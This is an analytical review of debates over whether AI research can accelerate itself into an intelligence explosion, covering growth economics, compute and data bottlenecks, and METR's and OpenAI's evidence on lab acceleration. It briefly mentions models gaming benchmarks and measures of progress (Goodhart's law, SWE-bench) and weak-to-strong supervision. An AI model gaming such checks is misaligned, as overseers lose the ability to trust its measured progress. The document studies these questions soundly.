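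The United States spends about $5 trillion a year on capital investment and $1 trillion on private R&D, and about 20 times as much on all labour as on R&D labour. Erdil and Barnett estimate that 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, probably around five times the effect of 1% more R&D. Somebody who owned AI that could do any job would therefore create more value by using it where the economy pays the most wages than by using it for R&D. The owner would usually earn more as well, because much of the benefit of research goes to other companies.

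Erdil and Barnett accept that AI that fully automated R&D, and did nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. That would more than double the long-run US growth rate of about 2% per person. The increase would fall well short of Cotra's tenfold threshold for transformative AI, but it would be large for a technology that only researchers used.

They also make an argument about the order in which AI will automate jobs. They took 14 tasks that a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists and judged that only six need just abstract reasoning. Only one of the five most important tasks met that standard. The others included handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. In a wider exercise, GPT-4.5 classified much of the work in 12 research occupations as requiring physical presence or complex computer use.

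They conclude that AI that could do all of this could already do most other jobs, so broad automation would come before the full automation of research. People would have warning, because several waves of job losses would have reshaped labour markets and public opinion before AI caused explosive growth or rapid medical progress. This contradicts *AI 2027*, where the White House becomes alarmed only after AI research has accelerated greatly.

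### Replies to Erdil and Barnett

The growth figures may understate research's contribution. Companies capture only part of the value of their discoveries, and researchers in different companies duplicate each other's work, so private spending is a poor guide to what research is worth to society. Erdil and Barnett consider this plausible but doubt it changes the ranking. Productivity varies across countries and periods for many reasons unrelated to formal research. Even if research explained all growth in total factor productivity, estimates by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues would imply that 1% more research spending raises output by about 0.3%, half the effect of 1% more labour.

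Another reply is that economic output is the wrong measure. A cure for cancer could be worth far more to patients than it adds to GDP. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that health gains from AI-based research may matter more for human well-being than its effect on growth. Barnett answers that technological progress also depends on infrastructure, equipment and ordinary labour, so saying that R&D adds less to output does not imply that technology matters less. This is a fair defence of the economic claim, but it leaves open how much good a few discoveries could do.

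The strongest objection is that AI research may be automated before many other jobs. AI researchers mostly write code, run experiments on computers and decide what to try next, without physical tasks such as preparing tissue samples. Critics add that labs have strong reasons to automate this work early, including high salaries and light regulation. Mistakes also do less harm than in surgery, since one excellent idea can make up for many failed experiments.

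We can therefore learn little about AI labs from the evidence on medical scientists. Erdil and Barnett can still argue that AI research requires good judgement and the ability to carry out long projects, and that an AI with those abilities could do most other office work. But it wouldn't necessarily be doing that work already. A lab might use it for its own research months before an insurer had finished its first trial. The 2026 Census figures fit this account slightly better than Erdil and Barnett's, since AI use is much more common in computing and publishing than in business as a whole.

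Erdil and Barnett argue separately that automating AI research alone probably wouldn't cause an explosion, because research also needs scarce compute for experiments. If that argument fails, the growth accounting cannot support their conclusion, because it describes an economy in which research had never improved the researchers. It also measures contributions to output, and a small sector can matter more to national power than its share of GDP suggests, as the critics point out for AI, chips and military technology.

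### Weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) offer a reason why change could be slow even if people learned quickly and regulators were not cautious. The economy consists of many tasks that depend on one another, so the scarcest tasks, which they call weak links, limit what the rest can achieve. An assembly line with infinitely fast robots at every station but one can go no faster than the person at the remaining station.

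Their model measures this dependence with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which shows how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Suppose AI could do tasks that account for a share s of the economy's costs, at infinite productivity, while everything else stayed the same. Output would rise by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, making software infinitely productive would raise GDP by about 2%. If σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain would be less than 1%. Work that people could do remotely with a computer accounts for perhaps a third of GDP, and automating all of it perfectly would raise GDP by less than a fifth with σ at 0.3.

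The results are very sensitive to σ. If it were 0.75, perfect automation of the same remote work would more than triple output, and if it were 1, output would be infinite. σ may also differ between a whole economy and a single lab. For example, caring for patients with dementia limits the economy in this model, but it does not directly limit a lab's research.

Jones and Tonetti then let automation spread over time. Better machines help produce new ideas, which improve machines further and let them take over more tasks. If this continues as it has in American business since 1950, average income is 3% above its previous trend in 2040 and 13% above it in 2060. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, when income is about 2.4 times its trend level. In this scenario, income in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless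 some essential tasks always need people.

The model's projections are still changing. In a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) showed later runs in which income is 4% above trend in 2040 and 15% above it in 2060. In the fast case, growth reaches 13% by 2040. The historical estimates behind the model are also shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to judge which tasks in each industry machines had taken over and when, a measurement they themselves call heroic. In their main estimate for private business, machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

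Critics object mainly to the speed of automation. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, on the view that AI will automate tasks earlier than even the fast case allows. History partly supports Jones and Tonetti, since US growth has stayed near 2% while computers have become roughly 100 million times more powerful since the early 1970s. But those computers could not take over most of the remaining tasks, and the lab-first view assumes that AI eventually can. Their model also allows explosive growth once the last weak links disappear.

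More fundamentally, the model cannot settle whether change could begin inside a lab, because Jones and Tonetti assume that research uses the same mixture of goods as the rest of the economy. Automation therefore reaches both at the same pace, and no choice of inputs can produce a lab that automates its own research years before the rest of the economy. The model is much better evidence about how quickly an AI invention would raise living standards than about how quickly a lab could make the invention.

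Weak links may also make harm come faster than benefits. Jones points out that raising output requires strengthening nearly every link, whereas an attacker needs to break only one. Someone with an AI superhuman at software engineering could do great damage by hacking the financial system or a virology lab, even if the economy had hardly begun to use such systems.

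## Whether AI research can speed itself up inside one company

Jones and Tonetti's model covers the whole economy, but we need a model of a single lab to find out whether AI research can accelerate on its own. Suppose AI does all of the lab's research on a fixed stock of chips. Each software improvement lets those chips run more AI researchers, or better ones, who then look for the next improvement. But each improvement is usually harder to find than the last, because researchers pick the easy ones first. Whether progress accelerates depends on which grows faster, the research force or the difficulty of the work.

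### The feedback condition

Let A stand for the level of the lab's software, scaled so that when A doubles, the same chips do twice as much research work. Two numbers then describe the loop:

- λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. Doubling the research work multiplies the growth rate of A by 2^λ. If λ is below 1, twice as many researchers make progress less than twice as fast, for instance because some of them duplicate each other's work.
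- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, the same amount of research work produces a growth rate 2^β times lower.

Because the AI researchers run on the software they are improving, a doubling of A also doubles the research work. Together, the two effects make A grow at a rate proportional to A^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Growth accelerates only if r = λ/β exceeds 1. Doublings take equally long if r is exactly 1 and get longer if r is below 1.

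The table assumes that β = 0.5 and that the first doubling takes six months. It compares a lab where r is 1.4 with one where r is 0.7.

| | r = 1.4 (λ = 0.7) | r = 0.7 (λ = 0.35) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.87 | 1.11 |
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 15 months |
| Ten doublings in total (about 1,000-fold) | Just under 3 years | Just over 8 years |

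If r is 1.4, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than four years. Software cannot improve without limit, so r must eventually fall below 1. If r is above 1 today, progress would accelerate at first, but the acceleration could end after three doublings or thirty.

A value of r below 1 doesn't rule out a year of dramatic progress either. If a lab with a thousand researchers suddenly gained the equivalent of a million, its progress would speed up sharply and then slow gradually. The condition also applies only to a lab that gets no new hardware. A lab that keeps buying chips can keep improving its models even if r is well below 1, although that would not be a software-only intelligence explosion.

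The value of r is difficult to estimate from the past. Software for AI has improved for decades, but people did the research, and they had more and more compute, so the record doesn't clearly show what additional labour would have achieved without more compute.

### Experiments need compute

So far, labour has been the model's only input to research. But AI researchers also have to test their ideas by training models, and each test occupies chips for hours or weeks. If a lab had a hundred times as many researchers and no more chips, most of them would spend their time waiting for chips.

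How much this slows the lab depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute for experiments. Jones and Tonetti use a counterpart of this σ for tasks in the whole economy. The next table is illustrative and uses assumed values for a lab in which labour and compute start out equally important. If compute stays fixed while labour grows to L times its starting level, research output becomes (½L^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ) times what it was, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. When σ is 1, the formula reduces to the square root of L.

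| Research labour | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.7 | Output if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 2.4 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 3.7 times | 10 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | About 5 times | No limit |

If σ is 0.7, even an infinite number of AI researchers could make research only about five times faster. If σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer for the economy, they could make research only about a third faster. If σ is 1, the speedup has no limit, but the lab still needs 100 times as much labour to produce 10 times as much output.

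This affects the feedback condition because λ measures what extra labour achieves. When σ is below 1 and compute stays fixed, λ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and r falls with it. A loop that started with r at 1.4 would eventually stop accelerating. The compute objection is therefore strongest as a claim about how far an intelligence explosion would go, and it rules one out only if σ is so low that the loop never starts.

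A lab can also get more from the compute it has, for example by making experiments use less of it. More efficient training code lets the same chips run more tests, and researchers can try many ideas on small models before committing much more compute to a large one. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of its progress towards recursive self-improvement, describes a test of how well its models can speed up training code. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster without changing the results. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The improvement is striking, but code for a small test model probably has far more room for improvement than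 the code a lab has already tuned for its largest training runs.

The other way is to choose experiments better, so that fewer are wasted. Anthropic looked at 129 moments in early 2026 when one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, took a detour that was unproductive for a while. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%. The results show improvement from one model to the next on a skill that saves compute, but they don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong.

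Both methods may have limits. Some algorithms show their value only in very large models, so a lab cannot discover these through small experiments, however many it runs or however well it chooses them.

Anthropic argues that AI can drive progress without good taste in research problems. Its main reason is that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, come years apart, and most progress consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Progress therefore depends mostly, the company says, on the tools and resources that determine how many experiments a lab can run and how quickly. If research taste does matter less than critics suppose for this reason, an awkward implication is that compute matters more.

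Nobody has good evidence on the value of σ in a frontier lab. To measure it, a lab would have to vary its labour and compute separately, but in practice labs expand both together. The best available evidence is how research has changed as labs have handed more of it to AI.

### More code and more finished tasks

Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the measure counts lines of code regardless of quality.

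Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes are useful, but Anthropic would never have assigned someone to them for that long, so the gain is smaller than four years of an engineer's work.

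Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated how much a researcher's total output would rise from producing eight times as much code. If coding used to take half of the researcher's time, the elasticity of substitution between coding and the rest of the job is 1, and the new code is as good as the old, total output would rise by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Output more than doubled in every model Kwa tried. But others at METR disagree with the assumptions, and the estimate falls if the new code is wordier or less valuable.

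Researchers' own estimates fall in a similar range but vary widely. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked how the company had worded the question and how long people spent answering it. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI tools, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing work worth only 1.4 to 2 times as much. This difference could arise if people use AI partly for tasks that weren't worth doing before. METR (2026) also reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of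 risk. METR objected to the survey's small sample and to its coarse questions and their framing, and noted that people tend to answer such questions inaccurately.

Labs also measure how often AI completes its tasks. Anthropic sorts its employees' sessions with Claude by difficulty and has another copy of Claude judge whether each session succeeded without corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours. That work would normally take two or three days.

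OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports less even results. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours by themselves, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that by early September, OpenAI's researchers were getting 3.1 days of machine work for every day they worked themselves. A day of machine work is not necessarily worth a day of human work, though, and people still have to find out which tasks went wrong.

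The agents do best when someone has already decided what counts as success. In one Anthropic project, they studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success was measured by how far they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

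METR found a similar divide in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models on skills relevant to AI research (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models continued to improve exponentially on tasks that a computer can check. They did much worse at tasks that required judgement. For example, METR's staff asked them to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he was not surprised that they fell short on open-ended tasks. The reason may be that labs train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets a reward for success. This works best when success is quick and easy to check, but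 it is slow and difficult to check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

Anthropic also estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation of the company's data by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads the research by mid-2027 and could be close to doing all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the work Claude already does, and METR's tests of judgement give some reason to doubt that.

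### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

None of these figures shows whether better AI arrives sooner. A lab could produce eight times as much code and still wait just as long for its experiments to finish. The feedback loop depends on how fast the lab's models improve, which METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic trying to measure.

Anthropic gave METR far more access than outsiders normally get. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked there from mid-August to late October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and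 October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The public evidence that AI research can speed itself up inside one company comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that merges many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on AECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from other developers, the estimate falls to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models are.

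METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of Anthropic's current speed-up, though other factors probably contributed to the early part, in late 2025. People still do the most important work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training by itself, although researchers saw signs that this might change soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

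Readers cannot check the most important steps. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 80% figure is thus an informed opinion, but outsiders can examine the benchmark trend themselves.

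Even the benchmark trend depends on models that the public couldn't use. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump from Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace of progress. Adding the unreleased models rules out that explanation. The result also surprised Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research post about the staff poll and had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year.

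A doubling may sound modest beside the figures for code. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why it isn't. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the result:

1. A model's capability depends on training compute as well as on the quality of the software. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra allows for uncertainty by using 2 to 3.
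2. Software research in turn needs both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and σ is 1, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. After several months, the required figure may be about 10.

The second step depends on σ. If σ is 0.7 instead of 1, the same two- to threefold acceleration in software requires roughly 5 to 26 times as much labour. If it is 0.5, no amount of labour could triple the speed. Cotra's estimate still matches informal reports from Anthropic employees that the company's internal models now speed them up about 12 times. Cotra compares this to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside the company. Such a researcher would be worth more than ten ordinary colleagues, who would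 have to divide up the work and coordinate.

If each improvement speeds up the next as much as the past year suggests, a simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, sooner than the AI Futures Project expected. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", defined as AI doubling the fastest pace the company kept up before AI contributed much. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR was more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It thought the models Anthropic had in July had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, and agreed with the company that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

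The most specific challenge to this reading comes from Tadepalli (2026), who argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that METR gives AI too much credit for the acceleration. When AI makes researchers more productive, each of them can use more experiments, so the company has a strong incentive to give them more compute. Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, ten times as much labour makes progress 3.5 times as fast, and tripling the compute for experiments multiplies that speed by 1.6. Once Tadepalli counts such an increase in compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

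METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully answer Tadepalli's objection, because a company can use more chips for experiments without its training compute growing any faster than before. But Tadepalli argues from Anthropic's incentives, and the data that could settle the question are not public. If the objection is right, AI still accelerated research, but partly by making it worthwhile to buy more compute. A lab with a fixed stock of chips would have gained less, and a software-only intelligence explosion requires research to accelerate without more chips.

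### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence, its record of pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, before it learns to answer questions or write programs on request. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted labs to use this measure as a basis for shared safety standards, and judged this urgent enough to justify showing competitors where OpenAI stood.

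Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed loss figures for 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5 in 2022, all tested on the same set of code from OpenAI's codebase. Until early 2026, loss (the logarithm of perplexity) fell by about 0.022 a year. From February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. AI might cause such a break if it had begun to accelerate research, but ordinary events at the company could also have produced it.

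The LessWrong user gw gives such an explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI was widely known to have failed for about two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research yielding results all at once. Spud appeared just when the curve bends. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of improvements already found, and then quickly put to use computing power it hadn't been able to use before. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, only that other explanations have to be better than this one.

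The curve gives some support to this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss, although GPT-5.2 came nearly three years later and was far more capable. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from later stages of training, which taught models to reason. The earlier rate of 0.022 was therefore unusually low, so the ratio of 7.1 is larger than it would be against a period when OpenAI focused on pretraining.

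The measurement may also be unreliable. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces for the model, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected the scores for this. The set of test code is also small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the way the scores were measured may have produced the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely.

A fall in loss doesn't translate directly into a more useful model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December and pointed out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Broader measures of capability do not show the break in OpenAI's curve. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026)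 reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use a longer answer or chain of reasoning. If so, better prediction of text would not produce an equal gain on tests that allow long answers or reasoning.

The loss curve is therefore weaker evidence for the feedback loop than METR's study of Anthropic. It does show that a lab can make very rapid progress on a central part of its technology while most of its users see only the models it chooses to release.

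### From faster research to an intelligence explosion

Faster research makes it more likely that AI will soon automate the whole research process. Whether progress would keep accelerating after that is a separate question. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher who has long studied this feedback loop, responds to METR's findings. He now thinks full automation is considerably closer than he used to think, but he has raised his probability of an intelligence explosion only moderately.

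Davidson considers what the findings imply for each link in the loop. Better models add more research labour than Davidson had expected, since a moderate rise in benchmark scores at Anthropic came with a large rise in labour. A given amount of research effort also seems to improve models more than expected, because techniques such as reinforcement learning made progress easier for a time. The β in the feedback condition may therefore have been lower than it seemed, though a temporary run of easy ideas would not keep it low.

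The evidence is thinnest on whether more labour can make up for scarce compute. Davidson argues that a doubling of overall progress through added labour rules out the severe bottlenecks that some economists expect. In the illustration above, if σ were 0.3, unlimited labour could speed up software research by only a third, far less than the two- to threefold increase that Cotra infers. But this reasoning assumes that compute for experiments stayed roughly the same, and Tadepalli objects that it probably grew. Even without that objection, a doubling is compatible with a σ of 0.7, where research would speed up for a while and then hit a ceiling. Davidson considers such a delayed bottleneck the most plausible kind, and still regards an intelligence explosion as far from inevitable.

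Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about the same question in the November debate that Patel hosted. Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, says the main difference between them is how likely they think a software-only explosion is. For one to happen, better AI would have to keep finding more efficient uses for a fixed pool of compute and a roughly fixed amount of real data, through many tenfold improvements, until a lab could make perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is not strong enough for much confidence in this, so he puts the chance at 10 to 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%.

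Kokotajlo again assumes that nobody slows the labs down substantially. He thinks they are close to automating the entire research process and that this is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027, though it could take until 2028 or 2029. Progress would then probably accelerate a great deal. AI now needs far more data than people do to learn the same thing, but he expects this and other current weaknesses to disappear fairly quickly, leaving systems that learn flexibly from all kinds of experience.

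METR's results favour Kokotajlo's view of the starting point, because they make it harder to argue that AI has barely affected AI research. They give much less support to his view of what follows, because they cover about a year in which people still chose the most important research directions and the supply of chips kept growing. Erdil is sceptical about a longer process, in which each improvement has to bring the next one sooner without much help from people or new chips.

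Erdil also expects AI to keep improving. He thinks that by the end of 2027 it will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. His median date for full automation is 2040. The two men also agree that their probabilities are not very far apart, and that a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion within a few years would be enough to require a serious plan.

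## Whether labs need data, revenue and hardware from the wider economy

Erdil's doubts concern a lab that gets hardly any new compute or real data. In practice, labs get their chips and much of their data from outside, and they pay for both with money from customers and investors. If a lab can get chips, data and money only by having many people and firms use its models, an intelligence explosion could not come before wide adoption. But slow adoption elsewhere need not hold back a lab that can manage with investors' money, a few heavy users and the chips it already has.

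### The argument that a lab cannot learn in isolation

Data causes the most disagreement. Tom Reed used to be a researcher at GovAI, an institute that studies AI governance. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI could fully automate AI research without superintelligence following soon afterwards. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. The argument runs as follows:

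1. Nobody gets good at most tasks without practising them, and this is true of AI models too.
2. For most kinds of work, labs have no record that a model could practise on. A model that learns more from each example gains nothing where there are no examples.
3. Simulations cannot fill the gap, because a lab has no way to check them against reality.
4. Some of the necessary information does not exist until buyers, voters or opponents have reacted to something.
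5. Labs therefore have to put their models to work throughout the economy to get the data, which is slow and expensive.

Reed's evidence on practice is that labs now train models in practice environments they buy or build, which are artificial tasks with built-in scoring. Mechanize, which makes these environments, says each one takes an engineer a week and repairs a single failure observed in a leading model. Reed thinks that if training produced intelligence that carried over easily, labs would not need to add skills in such small pieces. It would also be odd, in that case, for models to beat Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but lose at tic-tac-toe.

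Programming is the main exception, because the written code is the work itself and people have put huge amounts of it online. Reed guesses that without the internet, getting AI to code as well as it does today would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most other work is in the position coding would be in without the internet. The web contains plenty of advice on how to negotiate, but few records of what negotiators did at each step. A model trained on that advice learns to give advice rather than to negotiate.

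Reed's example of an unreliable test is SWE-bench, which measures how well models fix real software problems. Human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Programmers can discover this by asking the maintainers. A lab that wanted to train a model to win elections would have only its own test of campaigning, and a rising score might mean only that the model had become better at the test.

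The point about markets comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Millions of people reveal what they want through what they do, and no simulator can include their reactions to a product they haven't yet been offered. But this shows only that a lab needs some contact with buyers. A company can try a product on a few thousand people long before most people have heard of it.

Reed also allows that labs could recreate parts of the economy themselves, or take over one industry at a time and run it end to end. This would be expensive, but the lab would get real data without waiting for other firms to adopt AI. Reed expects the owners of such data to have more power than they realise, and cites Ukraine as an owner already using that power.

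### Self-driving cars and learner drivers

*Lab vs. Life*, from Second Thoughts, describes a similar argument that Narayanan and Kapoor made in 2025. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, became better than any human in a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, but it took more than two decades. Better software let them drive in more realistic conditions, where they collected better data for the next version.

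AlphaZero could play as many games as its computers allowed, because the rules of chess are complete and a lost game hurts nobody. A driverless car can kill someone, so its makers have to test each version carefully on real roads, where it also meets situations nobody thought to simulate. For example, one group of Waymo's cars crowded into a car park reserved for them and started honking at each other in the middle of the night.

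Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays in many other fields. Much of what organisations know is unwritten, and some of it is a trade secret. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy often requires experiments on people, and societies will not let AI developers run as many of these as they like. This limit on experiments would apply even to an AI that learned perfectly from every example, but it matters much less for AI research, where most experiments are on models.

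Davidson thinks better learning methods could remove much of the need for data. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, his side of the debate and the AI Futures Project both rely on a comparison with teenagers, who learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Teenagers start with some sixteen years' experience of how people and objects move, so the 20 hours understate the data involved. The comparison still shows that efficient learning is possible, but it doesn't show how soon a lab will work out how to do it.

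Davidson also expects a good learning method to transfer between fields. Law and medicine require different knowledge, but a person who moves from one to the other does not have to relearn language. If an AI could quickly learn law, computer games and drug discovery, its way of learning would probably work in other fields too. Its makers might then need to test it on only a small sample of physical-world tasks to confirm this.

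Reed doubts that a lab could invent such a method in isolation. Researchers have to test learning methods on varied problems to find out which is better, and he thinks only the outside world can supply enough variety. This claim is weaker than the one about practice, because researchers might need far fewer real problems to compare learning methods than a model would need to master every job.

Labs can also pay for data. Transformer reports that they spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers, and that by some guesses they use about 20% of their compute to generate more. In mathematics and coding, where checking an answer is easier than finding it, a model can generate many problems and solutions and keep those that pass. Other fields need experts. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for several leading labs, finds that a shortage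 of experts limits how quickly it can work. For example, few people are very good at attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses.

Reed's example is TSMC, the company that manufactures most advanced chips. Even if all its employees wore cameras and explained their work aloud, he expects a lab would need months of recordings to begin, its first attempt would fail, and learning to use this new kind of data would take longer still. He thinks such frictions could extend the take-off by several years. That delay would be a serious problem for *AI 2027*, but it is much shorter than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to take.

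Labs already have many users, including thousands of businesses whose staff use the models for real work. As Reed notes, labs would have to persuade these businesses to share records of that work. If the businesses agreed, a lab might get much of the data it needs while most organisations still made little use of AI.

### Patel's change of mind

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the November debate, used to agree with Reed. Reed credits him with the idea of a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which AI has to be used in the wider economy to keep improving. Transformer also quotes Patel's suspicion that models would need enormous numbers of examples from human experts in every skill.

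Patel changed his forecast for superintelligence in November 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would have put it at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and thinks this could plausibly happen in 2027.

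Progress in mathematics did much to persuade Patel. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By the autumn of 2026 a model had taken 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that the model solved the problem without that ability, and that AI research needs the ability less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want proofs partly for the understanding they bring, whereas a lab mainly wants to know whether a training method works.

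The comparison with mathematics is helpful but incomplete, because testing an idea about training often takes a lot of scarce compute, while checking a proof by computer takes almost none.

Patel's argument from mathematics is also mainly about AI research, which Reed grants for the sake of argument that AI can automate. They disagree about whether automating research would make AI good at everything else. Patel (2026) took up this question eleven days after the essay, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, while replying to Cindy Wu. Wu had argued that the hard part is defining a measure of progress that models cannot game, and that labs need data and practice environments to do so.

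Patel proposed measures that are not specific to any one job. Researchers could test how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. They could also train a model only on writing from before 1700 and see how soon it worked out general relativity. A model could not easily do well on all of these through narrow tricks.

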